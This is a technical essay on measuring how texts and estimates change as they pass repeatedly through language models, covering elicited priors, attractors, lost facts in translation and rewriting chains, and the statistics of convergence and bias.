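The theory predicts the attractor's position more reliably than the spread around it. With σ₀ = 1 and σₓ = 0.5, φ is 0.8. The long-run standard deviation can be 1.12, 0.83 or 0.75, depending on whether people remember a random guess or their best one and whether they add noise when they reproduce it. The average is the same in all three cases.

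### Asking GPT-4 for its priors

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, replaced the people with GPT-4. For each question, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1. To study lifespans, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. A program then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan for the next step. This design is simpler than a text transmission chain because only a number passes from step to step and the program generates the data.

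Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the answers settled after 2 steps for lifespans, 5 for film running times and 11 for film takings. The chains had only 12 steps, so for film takings there were almost no later steps to confirm that the answers had stopped changing. The most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare the distributions only by eye, from published graphs. For the reigns of the pharaohs, GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's.

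They also used the method on three future events for which no human priors were available. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

A prior elicited from a model should also help predict the model's answers to other questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. For proteins that turn the gene on, predictions from the elicited prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn it off, the correlations were 0.79 for the elicited prior and 0.72 for the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error. The elicited prior therefore contains some information about GPT-4's other answers, but it improves predictions only slightly.

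### Copying that looks like a belief

GPT-4 received the outcome of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and a program used that prediction to simulate the next 10 flips. Surprisingly, most predictions were close to 0 or 100 by the last step, consistent with a prior that nearly every coin is completely biased. People's answers show a similar pattern.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the model only scales up the proportion in its input, so that 7 heads in 10 flips becomes 70 in 100. The next 10 flips, simulated at that rate, might give 8 heads or 5. A chain that reaches 0 or 10 heads stays there forever, so all chains end at one extreme or the other, even though the model has no prior about the coin's bias. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

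Copying would produce this pattern quickly enough to explain the GPT-4 result. The chance that two flips of the simulated coin differ falls by an average of 10 per cent per step, so after 12 steps it is 28 per cent of its starting value. The same mathematics applies to Riis's refitted models, where a word that fills k of the M positions in a collection eventually fills all M with probability k/M and otherwise disappears.

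Cui and Yu vary the starting number of heads to detect copying. Copying preserves the average, so a chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 ends with all heads 70 per cent of the time, and one that starts with 3 does so 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini behaved this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended near half heads from every start, and Llama-3.1-70B ended toward the low end. GPT-4o almost always ended with all heads because it avoided predicting 0, so its chains could get stuck only at the other extreme.

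Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so they haven't shown that copying caused its result. Zhu and Griffiths's data could help settle the question, since their chains started from coins with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads. They estimate that the coin chains converged after one step, but they also describe the distribution as shifting gradually toward the extremes, which casts doubt on that estimate. For the gene questions, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. If they used it for the coins too, it could easily have missed answers that spread out equally in both directions.

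A chain can converge to the same distribution from every start even if the model isn't sampling from a posterior. All of Cui and Yu's models did so in the lifespan task, but a model that answered "about 80" to nearly every age would converge too, without any Bayesian reasoning. The test shows that different starts lead to the same distribution, which is what someone looking for an attractor needs to know, but it doesn't show why.

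Perez and colleagues avoid the problem by defining attractors without priors, which they doubt language models have in the sense that people do. Their definition also suits their tasks better, because an agent that continues a story isn't estimating a hidden quantity from data, so there is no obvious hypothesis for a prior to be about.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied iterated learning to training in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Over ten generations, they trained each model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. Each generation started from the same base model so that every learner would have the same biases. They scored how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. The score ended at 0.31 when the first passages were ordinary text and at 0.33 when they were artificially regular. Both scores had risen before they fell, and ten generations are too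 few to show whether they had stopped falling, so the similar final scores do not establish convergence.

### Estimating the distribution from late texts

A researcher can estimate a chain's stationary distribution without interpreting it. The standard procedure, from Markov chain Monte Carlo, is to start runs from widely different source texts, discard the early steps and pool the later texts. The number of steps to discard depends on how fast the chain converges. If each step multiplies the distance from the attractor by 0.95, that distance falls below 1 per cent of its initial value after about 90 steps.

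Pooling makes sense only if the runs agree with one another. The R-hat diagnostic, written R̂, tests this by comparing two variances. Let W be the average variance of the scores within a run over its late steps, and V the variance of the runs' averages. For long runs:

R̂ ≈ √(1 + V / W)

If all runs have settled into the same distribution, their averages are nearly equal and R̂ is close to 1. Statisticians now often require an R̂ below 1.01. In the earlier example with two attractors, the late averages were 3, 3, 7 and 7, and the variance within runs was about 0.10. These values give an R̂ of about 7.4.

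R̂ also detects a random walk. If the researcher discards the first half of each run, an unbounded random walk gives an R̂ of about 3 or more, however long it lasts, because the runs' averages move apart as fast as the spread within each run grows.

R̂ can be close to 1 even when all runs are still drifting, because runs that have met and drift together have similar averages. Splitting the late part of each run in half and treating the halves as separate runs exposes the drift. R̂ also checks only one score at a time, so it can miss differences on others. Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts might nearly pass on certainty, but if texts about Vietnam were added, the combined set would clearly fail on any score that measures topic.

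Pooled texts contain less information than their number suggests, because successive texts in a run resemble each other. In the linear model, scores k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ, as Xu and Griffiths's formulas imply. Adding up these correlations gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would estimate the average equally well:

n(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

400 late texts are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones when φ = 0.95, and to about 133 when φ = 0.5. Using only the last text of each run avoids this problem because separate runs are independent, but each text then takes a whole run to produce.

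### Estimating the distribution from transitions

The other approach is to count how often a text in one cluster is followed by a text in each of the others, then calculate the long-run shares as in the two-cluster example. This can work before the shares have settled, provided the runs visit every cluster and move between them often enough. With 20 observed moves in each direction, the estimated share of 0.29 for cluster A would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.43.

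Geng and colleagues tried this with individual sentences. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each of 450 sentences 500 times in a row and estimated a separate transition matrix from the first half of each chain. Each matrix had one state for every sentence that occurred at least five times, usually about ten sentences, and one for all other sentences. They then compared each matrix's stationary distribution with the sentences in the second half of the same chain.

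The median total variation distance was between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the collection of source sentences. Assuming that the second half would have the same frequencies as the first gave distances of 0.25 to 0.33, so using the matrix made the prediction worse.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 steps. They report that 66 to 76 per cent of the chains produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps. However, a settled chain would also keep producing new sentences if it had very many rare wordings to choose from.

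The matrices may be part of the problem. Their second eigenvalues were about 0.6 to 0.7, which implies a half-life of less than two steps. That is hard to reconcile with a chain that hasn't settled in 500 steps. Combining all the rare sentences into one state can hide slow movement among them. Geng and colleagues also added half a count to every possible transition to avoid zeros. With eleven states, a sentence that had occurred five times received more artificial counts than real ones, which makes a chain appear to converge faster than it does.

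Clusters of similar texts give fewer states with more visits to each, but they raise the question of whether a cluster behaves like a state of a Markov chain. If it does, the current cluster is enough to predict the next one, and squaring the one-step matrix gives the correct probabilities for two steps. For the two-cluster example, the squared matrix is:

| Current text | In A two steps later | In B two steps later |
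|---|---|---|
| In A | 0.904 | 0.097 |
| In B | 0.039 | 0.961 |

Suppose the researcher counts actual two-step transitions and finds that 94 per cent of texts in A are in A two steps later, and 97.6 per cent of texts in B are in B two steps later. Both figures are higher than predicted, so many runs must cross the border and come straight back. The long-run shares are still 0.29 and 0.71, but the two-step second eigenvalue is 1 − 0.06 − 0.024 = 0.916. Its square root gives a per-step value of about 0.957, so the half-life is nearly 16 steps instead of 10.

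The researcher can repeat the calculation with gaps of 5 or 10 steps until the half-life stops changing. Estimating a separate matrix for each source text is also worthwhile. If texts about sweeteners leave cluster A twice as often as texts about Vietnam, the clusters omit something that affects the next step, and the pooled shares will depend on how many source texts of each kind the researcher chose.

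## How is loss of the source's content measured?

To measure lost content, a researcher has to compare each text with its own source rather than with texts from other chains. A stationary distribution describes where a chain's texts end up, but not what they lost. For example, a chain of news summaries could settle at a stable length, tone and level of certainty and still lack the one figure a reader needed. Chains can also lose facts without their texts becoming alike, because they can garble their sources in many different ways.

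In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Amr Mohamed and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate an English news item into Thai and back 100 times. In the source text, a lorry driver received a fine after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round trip, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a rock fell from it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, and there had been an explosion on the road. The first and last versions both have 25 words, so comparing their lengths would not reveal the loss. The number 50,000 remained after every round trip, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

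### Five versions of one sentence

A rewrite can delete a fact, replace it with a different one, add something that wasn't in the source, or make a tentative claim firm by dropping a hedge. The table shows each of these changes, and a harmless rewording, applied to the sentence "The renovation will cost $4.7 million, and costs are likely to rise."

| Change | New version | Source words kept | Source facts kept | New version's claims that the source supports |
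|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | Refurbishment has a price of $4.7 million, which will probably increase. | 3 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Deletion | The renovation will cost $4.7 million. | 6 of 12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Substitution | The renovation will cost $7.4 million, and costs are likely to rise. | 11 of 12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Invention | The source sentence, plus "The mayor has resigned." | 12 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
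| Lost hedge | The renovation will cost $4.7 million, and costs will rise. | 9 of 12 | 2 of 2, or 1 of 2 if the hedge counts | 1 of 2 |

Word overlap can give the worst score to an accurate rewording and a nearly perfect score to a text that gets a price wrong. Edit distance has the same weakness, since turning 4.7 into 7.4 changes only two characters.

Embedding similarity is much less sensitive to rewording, but a wrong number also barely changes the score. Two sentences about the cost of the same renovation have similar embeddings even if they give different costs.

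A checklist of facts, written in advance from the source text, catches deletions and substitutions in any wording. It misses inventions, because nobody can list them beforehand. To catch those, a researcher can split the new text into separate claims and check each against the source text. FActScore, one of the measures that Mohamed and colleagues used, does this, but it misses deletions. A text that keeps only one true sentence from the source gets a perfect score, so measuring both kinds of loss takes both checks.

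Asking readers to answer questions from the final text tests whether they can still use the source's information. Asking "What was worth £50,000?" would have exposed the problem in the lorry story. However, the questions cover only what somebody thought to ask, and the answers depend on who gives them. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people a four-question quiz on a news article. People got 81 per cent right after reading the original and 42 per cent after reading a version that had passed through 100 steps. The original contains all four answers, so the other 19 per cent were the readers' own mistakes. The later version contains only two of the answers. If people again got 81 per cent of the answerable questions right, they would score about 40 per cent on the whole quiz, so the missing facts can explain almost the whole drop.

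### Nine facts out of 26

That article comes from Ghafouri and Ferrara's Study 1, the most detailed record so far of what a chain drops. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 elements in it, such as names, dates, percentages and hedges. They ran the story through Gemini 3.0 Flash 100 times, for 100 steps each, with the usual instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. An average of 8.8 elements (34 per cent) survived. About two thirds disappeared in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off. A final rewrite for a human reader neither restored nor removed many elements.

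| Type of element | Number in the article | Survival after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation name | 1 | 50% | over 100 |
| Sum of money, quantities | 4 | high | over 100 |
| Dates | 4 | 35% | between 7 and 57 |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% | between 7 and 57 |
| Names of people | 3 | 25–50% | between 7 and 57 |
| Percentages, quotes, duration | 7 | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
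| Claims, hedges | 5 | under 25% | 1 |

Here the half-life is simply the step at which survival reached 50 per cent, and it doesn't imply a constant rate.

The differences in the table may reflect how much each element matters to this story, rather than a tendency of language models to preserve place names and discard percentages. The article's only place name, Riverside, is the subject of the whole story, whereas one of the percentages concerns an old parks project that a councilman mentions in passing. An article with a percentage in the headline and an incidental place name would help to separate the two explanations.

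Some of the loss also followed from the instruction, since an agent told to share the important parts can reasonably leave out the parks project. Two extra conditions would show how much of the loss the instruction didn't call for. In one, the agents would be told to pass on everything. In the other, a single agent would summarise the original in 50 words. If that summary kept much the same facts as the chain's final text, the other 99 steps would have added little to the loss.

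Ghafouri and Ferrara call the level of about nine elements an attractor, although they tested only one article and the runs didn't all end with the same nine facts. The vote count, for example, survived in 30 per cent of the runs.

### Similarity stayed high

Two thirds of the 26 elements disappeared, but the average embedding similarity to the source text fell only to about 0.78. Reading that score as 78 per cent preserved would suggest that about 20 elements survived. The similarity stayed high because the embedding mostly picks up a text's topic, and the shortened texts were still about renovating Riverside's libraries. Twelve of the elements belonged to types with survival below 25 per cent, and these twelve included most of what a reader would need to judge the plan, such as the survey results and the objections to the timetable.

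The average length fell by 74 per cent, to about 50 words. Cutting words without regard to content would have left about 6.7 elements, but 8.8 remained, so the chains kept facts slightly better than words. Length and similarity don't show which facts were lost or whether the remaining ones are still correct.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from these two measures that the chains compress the article without substituting anything. The one final version they print, after the rewriting for human readers, doesn't fit that description. It keeps nine or ten of the elements, which is typical, but it says the project starts in "January 2024", although the original gave no year for January. It also turns the 40 per cent by which the parks project had exceeded its budget into a possible overrun of the library project. Simply searching for "January" and "40%" would count both details as retained. Checking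 every claim in all 100 final texts against the article would show how common such errors are.

Counting lost hedges alone doesn't show whether claims became more certain, because a claim may have disappeared along with its hedge. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the rapid loss of hedges inflates certainty, because claims arrive without their qualifications, but the claims disappeared just as fast. The printed version also has new hedges, including a "high probability" of delays. A better measure would be how often a claim lost its hedge in the runs where the claim survived. Ghafouri and Ferrara's separate experiment, in which hedged texts became more assertive, is stronger evidence of inflated certainty.

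A checklist of topics can also overstate how much content survives. Another of their source texts sets out, in 273 words, four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The printed final version is two sentences that name free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation as a "four-pillar framework". A checklist would count all four topics as preserved, even though none of the arguments survived.

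### A hundred round trips through another language

Translation is a cleaner test of content loss than an instruction to "share the important parts", because a translator isn't allowed to omit anything. Mohamed and colleagues told their models to preserve all the original meaning. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and sent each text through 100 round trips (two steps each) between English and another language. They compared every English version with the source text, using several measures of word and character overlap, an embedding-based score and FActScore, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

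The table gives the average gradient of FActScore for the news articles. A more negative number means a faster loss of accuracy.

| Other language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

The standard errors are about half the size of the gradients, so the difference between French and German may be due to chance, but Thai was the worst language for both models in all three collections. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that some languages did better because they use the Latin alphabet or because the models had seen more of them in training. The training explanation fits better, since Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet but did worse than Chinese with Mistral.

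The gradients are useful for ranking languages but not for calculating how much of the source's content survives. In one of the more complicated chains, FActScore ended at 0.04 with a reported gradient of −0.036. A fall from 1 to 0.04 over 100 rounds averages less than 0.01 per round, so the reported gradients can't be average changes per round.

In the complicated chains, each round passed through at least two other languages, with a randomly chosen model for each translation. With French and Thai, and with Llama and Mistral as the translators, FActScore fell to 0.063 after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054. The lower score may reflect the number of translations rather than the added complexity, because the second design has five translations per round and the first has three. After ten rounds, texts in the second design had been translated 50 times, compared with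 30 in the first. Both designs ended at 0.04, as did a third with an extra model.

When the task was to rephrase 30 news articles, the overlap scores fell quickly, while FActScore fell more steadily and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 steps. Someone who looked only at word overlap would have thought that most of the content was lost early.

Temperature made a large difference to accuracy in the French chains. Near zero, it dipped in the first two round trips and then held steady, while at temperature 1 it kept falling. In one article, UEFA, European football's governing body, fined the English and Irish football associations after fans booed the anthems before a match. The chain near temperature zero preserved this. At 0.75, the anthems themselves were described as offensive, which is a substitution. At 1, the associations were punished for unspecified "incidents", which is a deletion.

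Mohamed and colleagues also compared three instructions: a bare request to translate, their usual instruction, and a stricter version that forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail. The texts preserved more of the source's content as the instructions became stricter.

### One phrase in the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that simulate societies with language models, includes another test of wording. The researchers repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment with 20 source texts, five runs per text and 15 GPT-3.5 agents in each chain. They told the agents in some chains to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", told those in others to be as inaccurate as possible, and asked the rest only to relay the message.

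Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the source text fell by an extra 0.011 per step. That adds up to about 0.17 over 15 steps, a large effect for one short phrase. The researchers argue that fidelity was high in the earlier experiment because of its instruction, rather than because the agents naturally tend to be accurate. That seems right, and it means that a figure for lost content is hard to interpret without the exact wording of the instruction.

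They also found no significant difference between the neutral chains, whose agents weren't asked to be accurate, and the deliberately inaccurate ones (p = 0.079). The two groups may still have differed in accuracy, because a non-significant result doesn't establish that there is no difference, and the only measure was embedding similarity. If an agent doubled every number in a text, the result would be very inaccurate, but its embedding would hardly change. A checklist might have separated the two groups easily.

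### Edits that can be undone

Writing a checklist for every document takes a lot of work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids much of this work by using edits that can be exactly reversed. For example, one step might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the next would merge them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original, so the result can be checked against the original.

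They built 310 such work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 steps. Each step ran in a fresh session. For each field, they wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not lower it. The table shows the scores for four models, where 100 is a perfect reconstruction.

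| Model | Score after 2 steps | Score after 20 steps | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The first three were among the best models in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The results also varied with the type and length of the document. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. GPT 5.4's final score was 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for documents of about 10,000.

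In individual runs, most of the loss came in sudden, large drops, although the averages look like steady erosion. Round trips that lost 10 points or more accounted for at least 80 per cent of the total loss in every model, while many others were nearly perfect. The average loss also slowed down. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip but still scored 71.5 after ten and, in a longer test, 58.7 after fifty.

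Laban and colleagues also separate deletion from corruption by counting parts. If 90 of 100 ledger entries remain and the overall score is 60, deletion accounts for 10 of the 40 lost points and corruption for the other 30. Deletion made up 70 to 73 per cent of the loss with GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent with the two Claude 4.6 models. So a shrinking document is a fair warning sign with weak models but a poor one with strong models. The count doesn't detect deletion when a model drops ten entries and invents ten others.

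GPT 5.4 finished at about 87 when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, but at about 67 when the edits varied. Repetition seems to let a model settle into a form of the document that it can reproduce, while each new kind of edit brings new kinds of error. Experiments that use a single instruction throughout may therefore underestimate the loss in ordinary work, where the tasks keep changing.

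The method can't test tasks with no inverse, such as summarising, so it couldn't replace the checklist in the library study. It also doesn't measure how well the model does the edit. A model that only partly completes the first edit has less to undo. In a check, GPT 5.4 classified about one step in six as partly done, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Laban and colleagues used the detailed scores from the field-specific programs to test the general-purpose instruments. The test used about 4,600 pairs of original and reconstructed documents whose lengths were within 20 per cent of each other. The rank correlation with the detailed scores was about 0.4 for edit distance, word overlap and one of the embedding models, and 0.47 for GPT 5.4 as a judge. The word-based measures scored harmless rewording too low, while embeddings and language-model judges gave scores that were too high to documents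 that looked right but contained serious errors. Most of the correlations rose to between 0.5 and 0.65 when pairs of very different lengths were included, so some of the apparent success of these instruments comes from detecting that text is missing.

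## How many source texts, runs and steps does a reliable estimate need?

The number of source texts usually limits an estimate's reliability more than the number of runs or steps does. After a few runs of a text, further runs add little. Perez and colleagues fitted each line to 100 points, but those points came from only 20 source texts. More runs also don't reduce some errors, because these push every estimate in the same direction. For example, noisy scores and short chains both tend to make an attractor look stronger than it is.

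### A hundred points from 20 texts

Runs of the same source text share a topic and a set of facts, so they tend to end in similar places. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this. It is the share of the scatter around the fitted line that lies between source texts rather than between runs of the same text. With K source texts and m runs of each, the data are worth this many independent points:

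K × m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If r is 0.8, 20 texts with five runs each are equivalent to 100 / 4.2, or about 24, independent points. The true standard error of the slope is then about twice the one from an ordinary regression. Increasing the runs per text from five to 100 would take 20 times as many runs and be equivalent to only 25 points, while 100 texts with one run each would be equivalent to 100.

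The value of r varies between experiments. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the source text accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in final certainty and just under half of the variance in final emotional intensity. If these shares are used as rough values of r, 100 points from 20 texts would give about as much information as 64 independent points for certainty and 34 for emotional intensity.

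For their five posts about moving to Seattle, the line through the posts' average intensities has a slope of 0.46. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.53, but treating the five posts as the units gives one of about −0.4 to 1.3, which includes complete convergence, no convergence and movement apart.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each source text and fit the line to the averages. If every text has the same number of runs, the slope stays the same and the standard error becomes realistic. Another is to resample whole texts:

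1. Draw 20 source texts at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and take all the runs of each.
2. Fit the line and record the slope and the position.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

With fewer than about ten texts, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow, so a t-interval based on the averages is safer. A mixed-effects regression, which gives each group of related measurements its own random deviation, also works. *The PIMMUR Principles* used one in its telephone-game experiment.

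A slope cannot be estimated from a single source text. Ghafouri and Ferrara's 100 runs of one library story give a precise figure for the share of facts that survives in that story. But if that share varied between news stories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an estimate for news stories in general would be uncertain by about 20 points either way, however many times the one story was run.

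Source texts can also have very unequal influence on the slope. In Perez and colleagues' toxicity lines, five social media comments supply most of the variation. If these scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and the other 15 texts scored 0, the most toxic comment would supply about half of the variation that determines the slope, and the two most toxic would supply about three quarters. Adding ten more rude comments would improve the estimate, while adding more news articles would hardly help.

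### Noisy scores look like attraction

Random scoring errors make the fitted line too flat even if the chain leaves every text exactly as it was, because source texts with extreme scores partly owe them to luck and will probably score closer to the average at the end. If V is the variance of the source texts' true scores and E is the variance of the scoring error, the expected slope is:

s × V / (V + E)

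When the scores are pure noise, V and the slope are both 0. The regression then gives an attractor of strength 1 at the average of the noise.

Real judges can be noisy enough to distort the strength estimate. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured a standard deviation of 2.11 in the ratings of their most intense post. If the ratings of all five of their posts varied that much, and each post had only one initial rating, a chain that changed nothing would give a slope of about 0.35, and so an estimated strength of 0.65. Averaging 100 initial ratings per post would raise the slope to 0.98. The regression has to use this average in place of each run's own initial rating. Errors in the final scores are less harmful, since they add scatter without flattening the line.

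Repeated scoring doesn't help if the scorer always gives a text the same number. Perez and colleagues measured positivity with a program that looks up words in a rated list. If it counts the "killer" in "a killer deal" as negative, it will do so every time until an agent rewords the phrase. The score would then rise as if the text had become more positive. Length has no such error, which may partly explain why it showed weaker attraction than toxicity. Scoring the same texts with a different kind of scorer would test this.

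Choosing extreme source texts by a noisy score causes the same problem. Suppose the true intensities of a collection of texts average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. A text chosen for its rating of 7 has a true intensity of about 5.5 on average. Even if nobody changes the text, its next rating will average about 5.5, which is half as far from 4 as the first rating. A researcher can avoid this by choosing texts with one set of ratings and using a fresh set in the regression.

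Scores that bunch at the end of a scale also flatten the fitted line. If a chain lowers every text by 3 points but scores can't go below 0, source texts that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 end at 0, 0, 0 and 1. The fitted slope is 0.3, which suggests a strength of 0.7, although the only process is a common shift. The calculated attractor position is −0.7, below the bottom of the scale.

Toxicity scores are likely to have this problem, because they are probabilities and most ordinary texts score close to 0. One option is to convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which puts 0.001 and 0.01 as far apart as 0.50 and 0.91. The conversion also magnifies the classifier's errors near 0, so it helps to report how many final texts score near 0, whichever scale the regression uses.

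### Short chains exaggerate the pull

A researcher can also estimate the per-step factor φ within runs by regressing each score on the previous one. This uses every step instead of just the first and last, but in a short run the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the pull look too strong.

The regression has to estimate the level that a run returns to from the same few scores it uses to estimate the pull toward that level. A chance rise late in the run raises the run's average, so all the earlier scores look low by comparison. The rise that follows them then looks like a pull toward the average.

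For one run of T steps, the bias is roughly:

−(1 + 3φ) / T

With φ = 0.95 and 50 steps, the bias is −0.077, so the estimate averages about 0.87 and the half-life appears to be 5 steps instead of 13.5. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) gives the formula as (−3φ + 1)/T. The plus sign must be an error, because unrelated scores measured from their own average have a correlation of about −1/T.

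The formula is crude for very short runs. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) reports simulations of 10,000 series for each of 191 values of φ between −0.95 and 0.95. With 15 observations, the average bias was −0.080, where the formula gives −0.067. The paper's correction removes nearly all the bias. With 15 observations, estimates above 0.5 become values close to 1 after correction, so an apparent half-life of one step is compatible with almost no pull. The corrected estimates are also more scattered, and their typical error at 15 observations rose from 0.263 to 0.286.

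Single runs give imprecise estimates even when they are fairly long. In Krone and colleagues' simulations, estimates of φ from 100 observations still had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.10. If φ is estimated at 0.9, an error of 0.05 in either direction means the half-life could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 steps. The usual significance test is of little use here because it tests whether φ differs from 0, while distinguishing an attractor from a random walk requires testing whether φ is less than 1.

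### More runs don't remove the bias

If each run has its own level, fitting one φ to many runs reduces the scatter of the estimate but not its bias. Economists call this Nickell bias. Stephen Nickell derived it in 1981 for data that follow many people or firms over a few years. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, gives the approximation −(1 + φ)/T for runs of T steps that start in their settled state, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bias. With a true φ of 0.95, 100 runs and 50 steps, the confidence interval would be about 0.89 to 0.91, and adding runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

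The table compares several estimates for that case. It uses Nickell's exact formula, which gives a somewhat larger bias than the approximation.

| Data and method | Average estimate of φ | Apparent half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| One run | 0.87 | 5 |
| Many runs that start in their settled state | 0.90 | 7 |
| The same runs, with the half-panel jackknife | 0.955 | 15 |
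| Many runs that start 3 points from their level, with noise of 0.1 per step | 0.946 | 12.5 |

The half-panel jackknife estimates φ from all the steps, then separately from the first and second halves of the runs. Each half has half as many steps and therefore about twice the bias, so the difference between the estimates reveals how large the bias is. *Inference for the panel ARMA-GARCH model* (2024) writes the correction as:

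corrected φ = 2 × full estimate − average of the two half estimates

In the example, the full estimate is 0.901 and the half estimates average 0.847, so the corrected estimate is 0.955. *Half-Panel Jackknife Fixed Effects Estimation of Panels with Weakly Exogenous Regressors* (Chudik, Pesaran and Yang, 2016) shows that the method reduces the bias from order 1/T to order 1/T². The proof assumes that the statistical behaviour of the process stays the same throughout. A transmission chain often approaches the attractor in its first half and only moves around it in the second, so the method suits the late part of a chain better than the whole chain.

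Transmission chains have an advantage over firms because the researcher chooses where they start. The proof in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) helps to explain why this matters. It shows that the term behind Nickell bias doesn't depend on the first observation. The bias in φ is that term divided by the variation in the scores, so it is smaller when a run starts far from its level and its scores vary much more. This is why the last row of the table is close to the true value. Source texts with widely spread scores therefore help with estimating the speed of the pull as well as with detecting it.

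Giving all runs the same level avoids Nickell bias but can cause the opposite error. If the texts settle at different levels, their lasting differences look like slow convergence. *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* (Mendez, 2026) estimates how persistent employment was in 140 British firms. Assuming a shared level gives 0.962, a half-life of 18 years, while allowing separate levels gives 0.626, a half-life of 1.5 years. A method designed to avoid both errors gives 0.927, or 9 years. Both simple regressions are easy to run on a set of chains as a check, since the true value usually lies between their estimates.

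Scoring errors lower the estimate of φ further. If errors make up a fifth of the variance within a run, a φ of 0.95 is estimated as 0.76, and the estimated half-life falls from 13.5 steps to 2.5. Dividing the correlation between scores two steps apart by the correlation between scores one step apart still gives φ, because random scoring errors reduce both correlations by the same proportion. This ratio is noisy, so estimating it reliably takes many runs.

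Regressing final scores on source scores avoids the short-series bias, because later steps in the chain can't affect the source text's score. Someone who only wants the attractor strength over 50 steps doesn't need to estimate φ within runs.

### A slow chain can look settled

With φ = 0.99, a text that starts 2 points from the attractor is still 1.34 points away after 40 steps and 1.21 after 50. If each step adds noise of 0.1, the average change over those ten steps with five runs has a standard error of about 0.13, which is as large as the expected change. A plot of the averages could therefore easily look flat while the text is still more than half its starting distance from the attractor.

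Guo and colleagues faced this limit in their training experiment, which had ten generations. The changes got smaller from generation 7 on, and they describe the state at generation 10 as a well-defined attractor. But the exponential curve they fitted to the changes reaches 95 per cent of the total only at generation 17, and it puts about a sixth of the change after generation 10. Running the experiment to generation 17 would be a good test of the curve.

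### A weak attractor has no clear position

The formula for the position, I / (1 − s), is unstable when s is near 1. Suppose the source texts score 5 on average and the final texts 5.2. Every fitted line passes through that pair of averages, and the position depends on the slope:

| Slope | Strength | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.27 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.3 |
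| 0.90 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 25 |

An error of 0.05 in the slope barely changes the estimated position of the strong attractor, but it moves the estimate for the weak one by up to 2 points. If the confidence interval for the slope includes 1, the data are compatible with there being no attractor, and the position is unknown.

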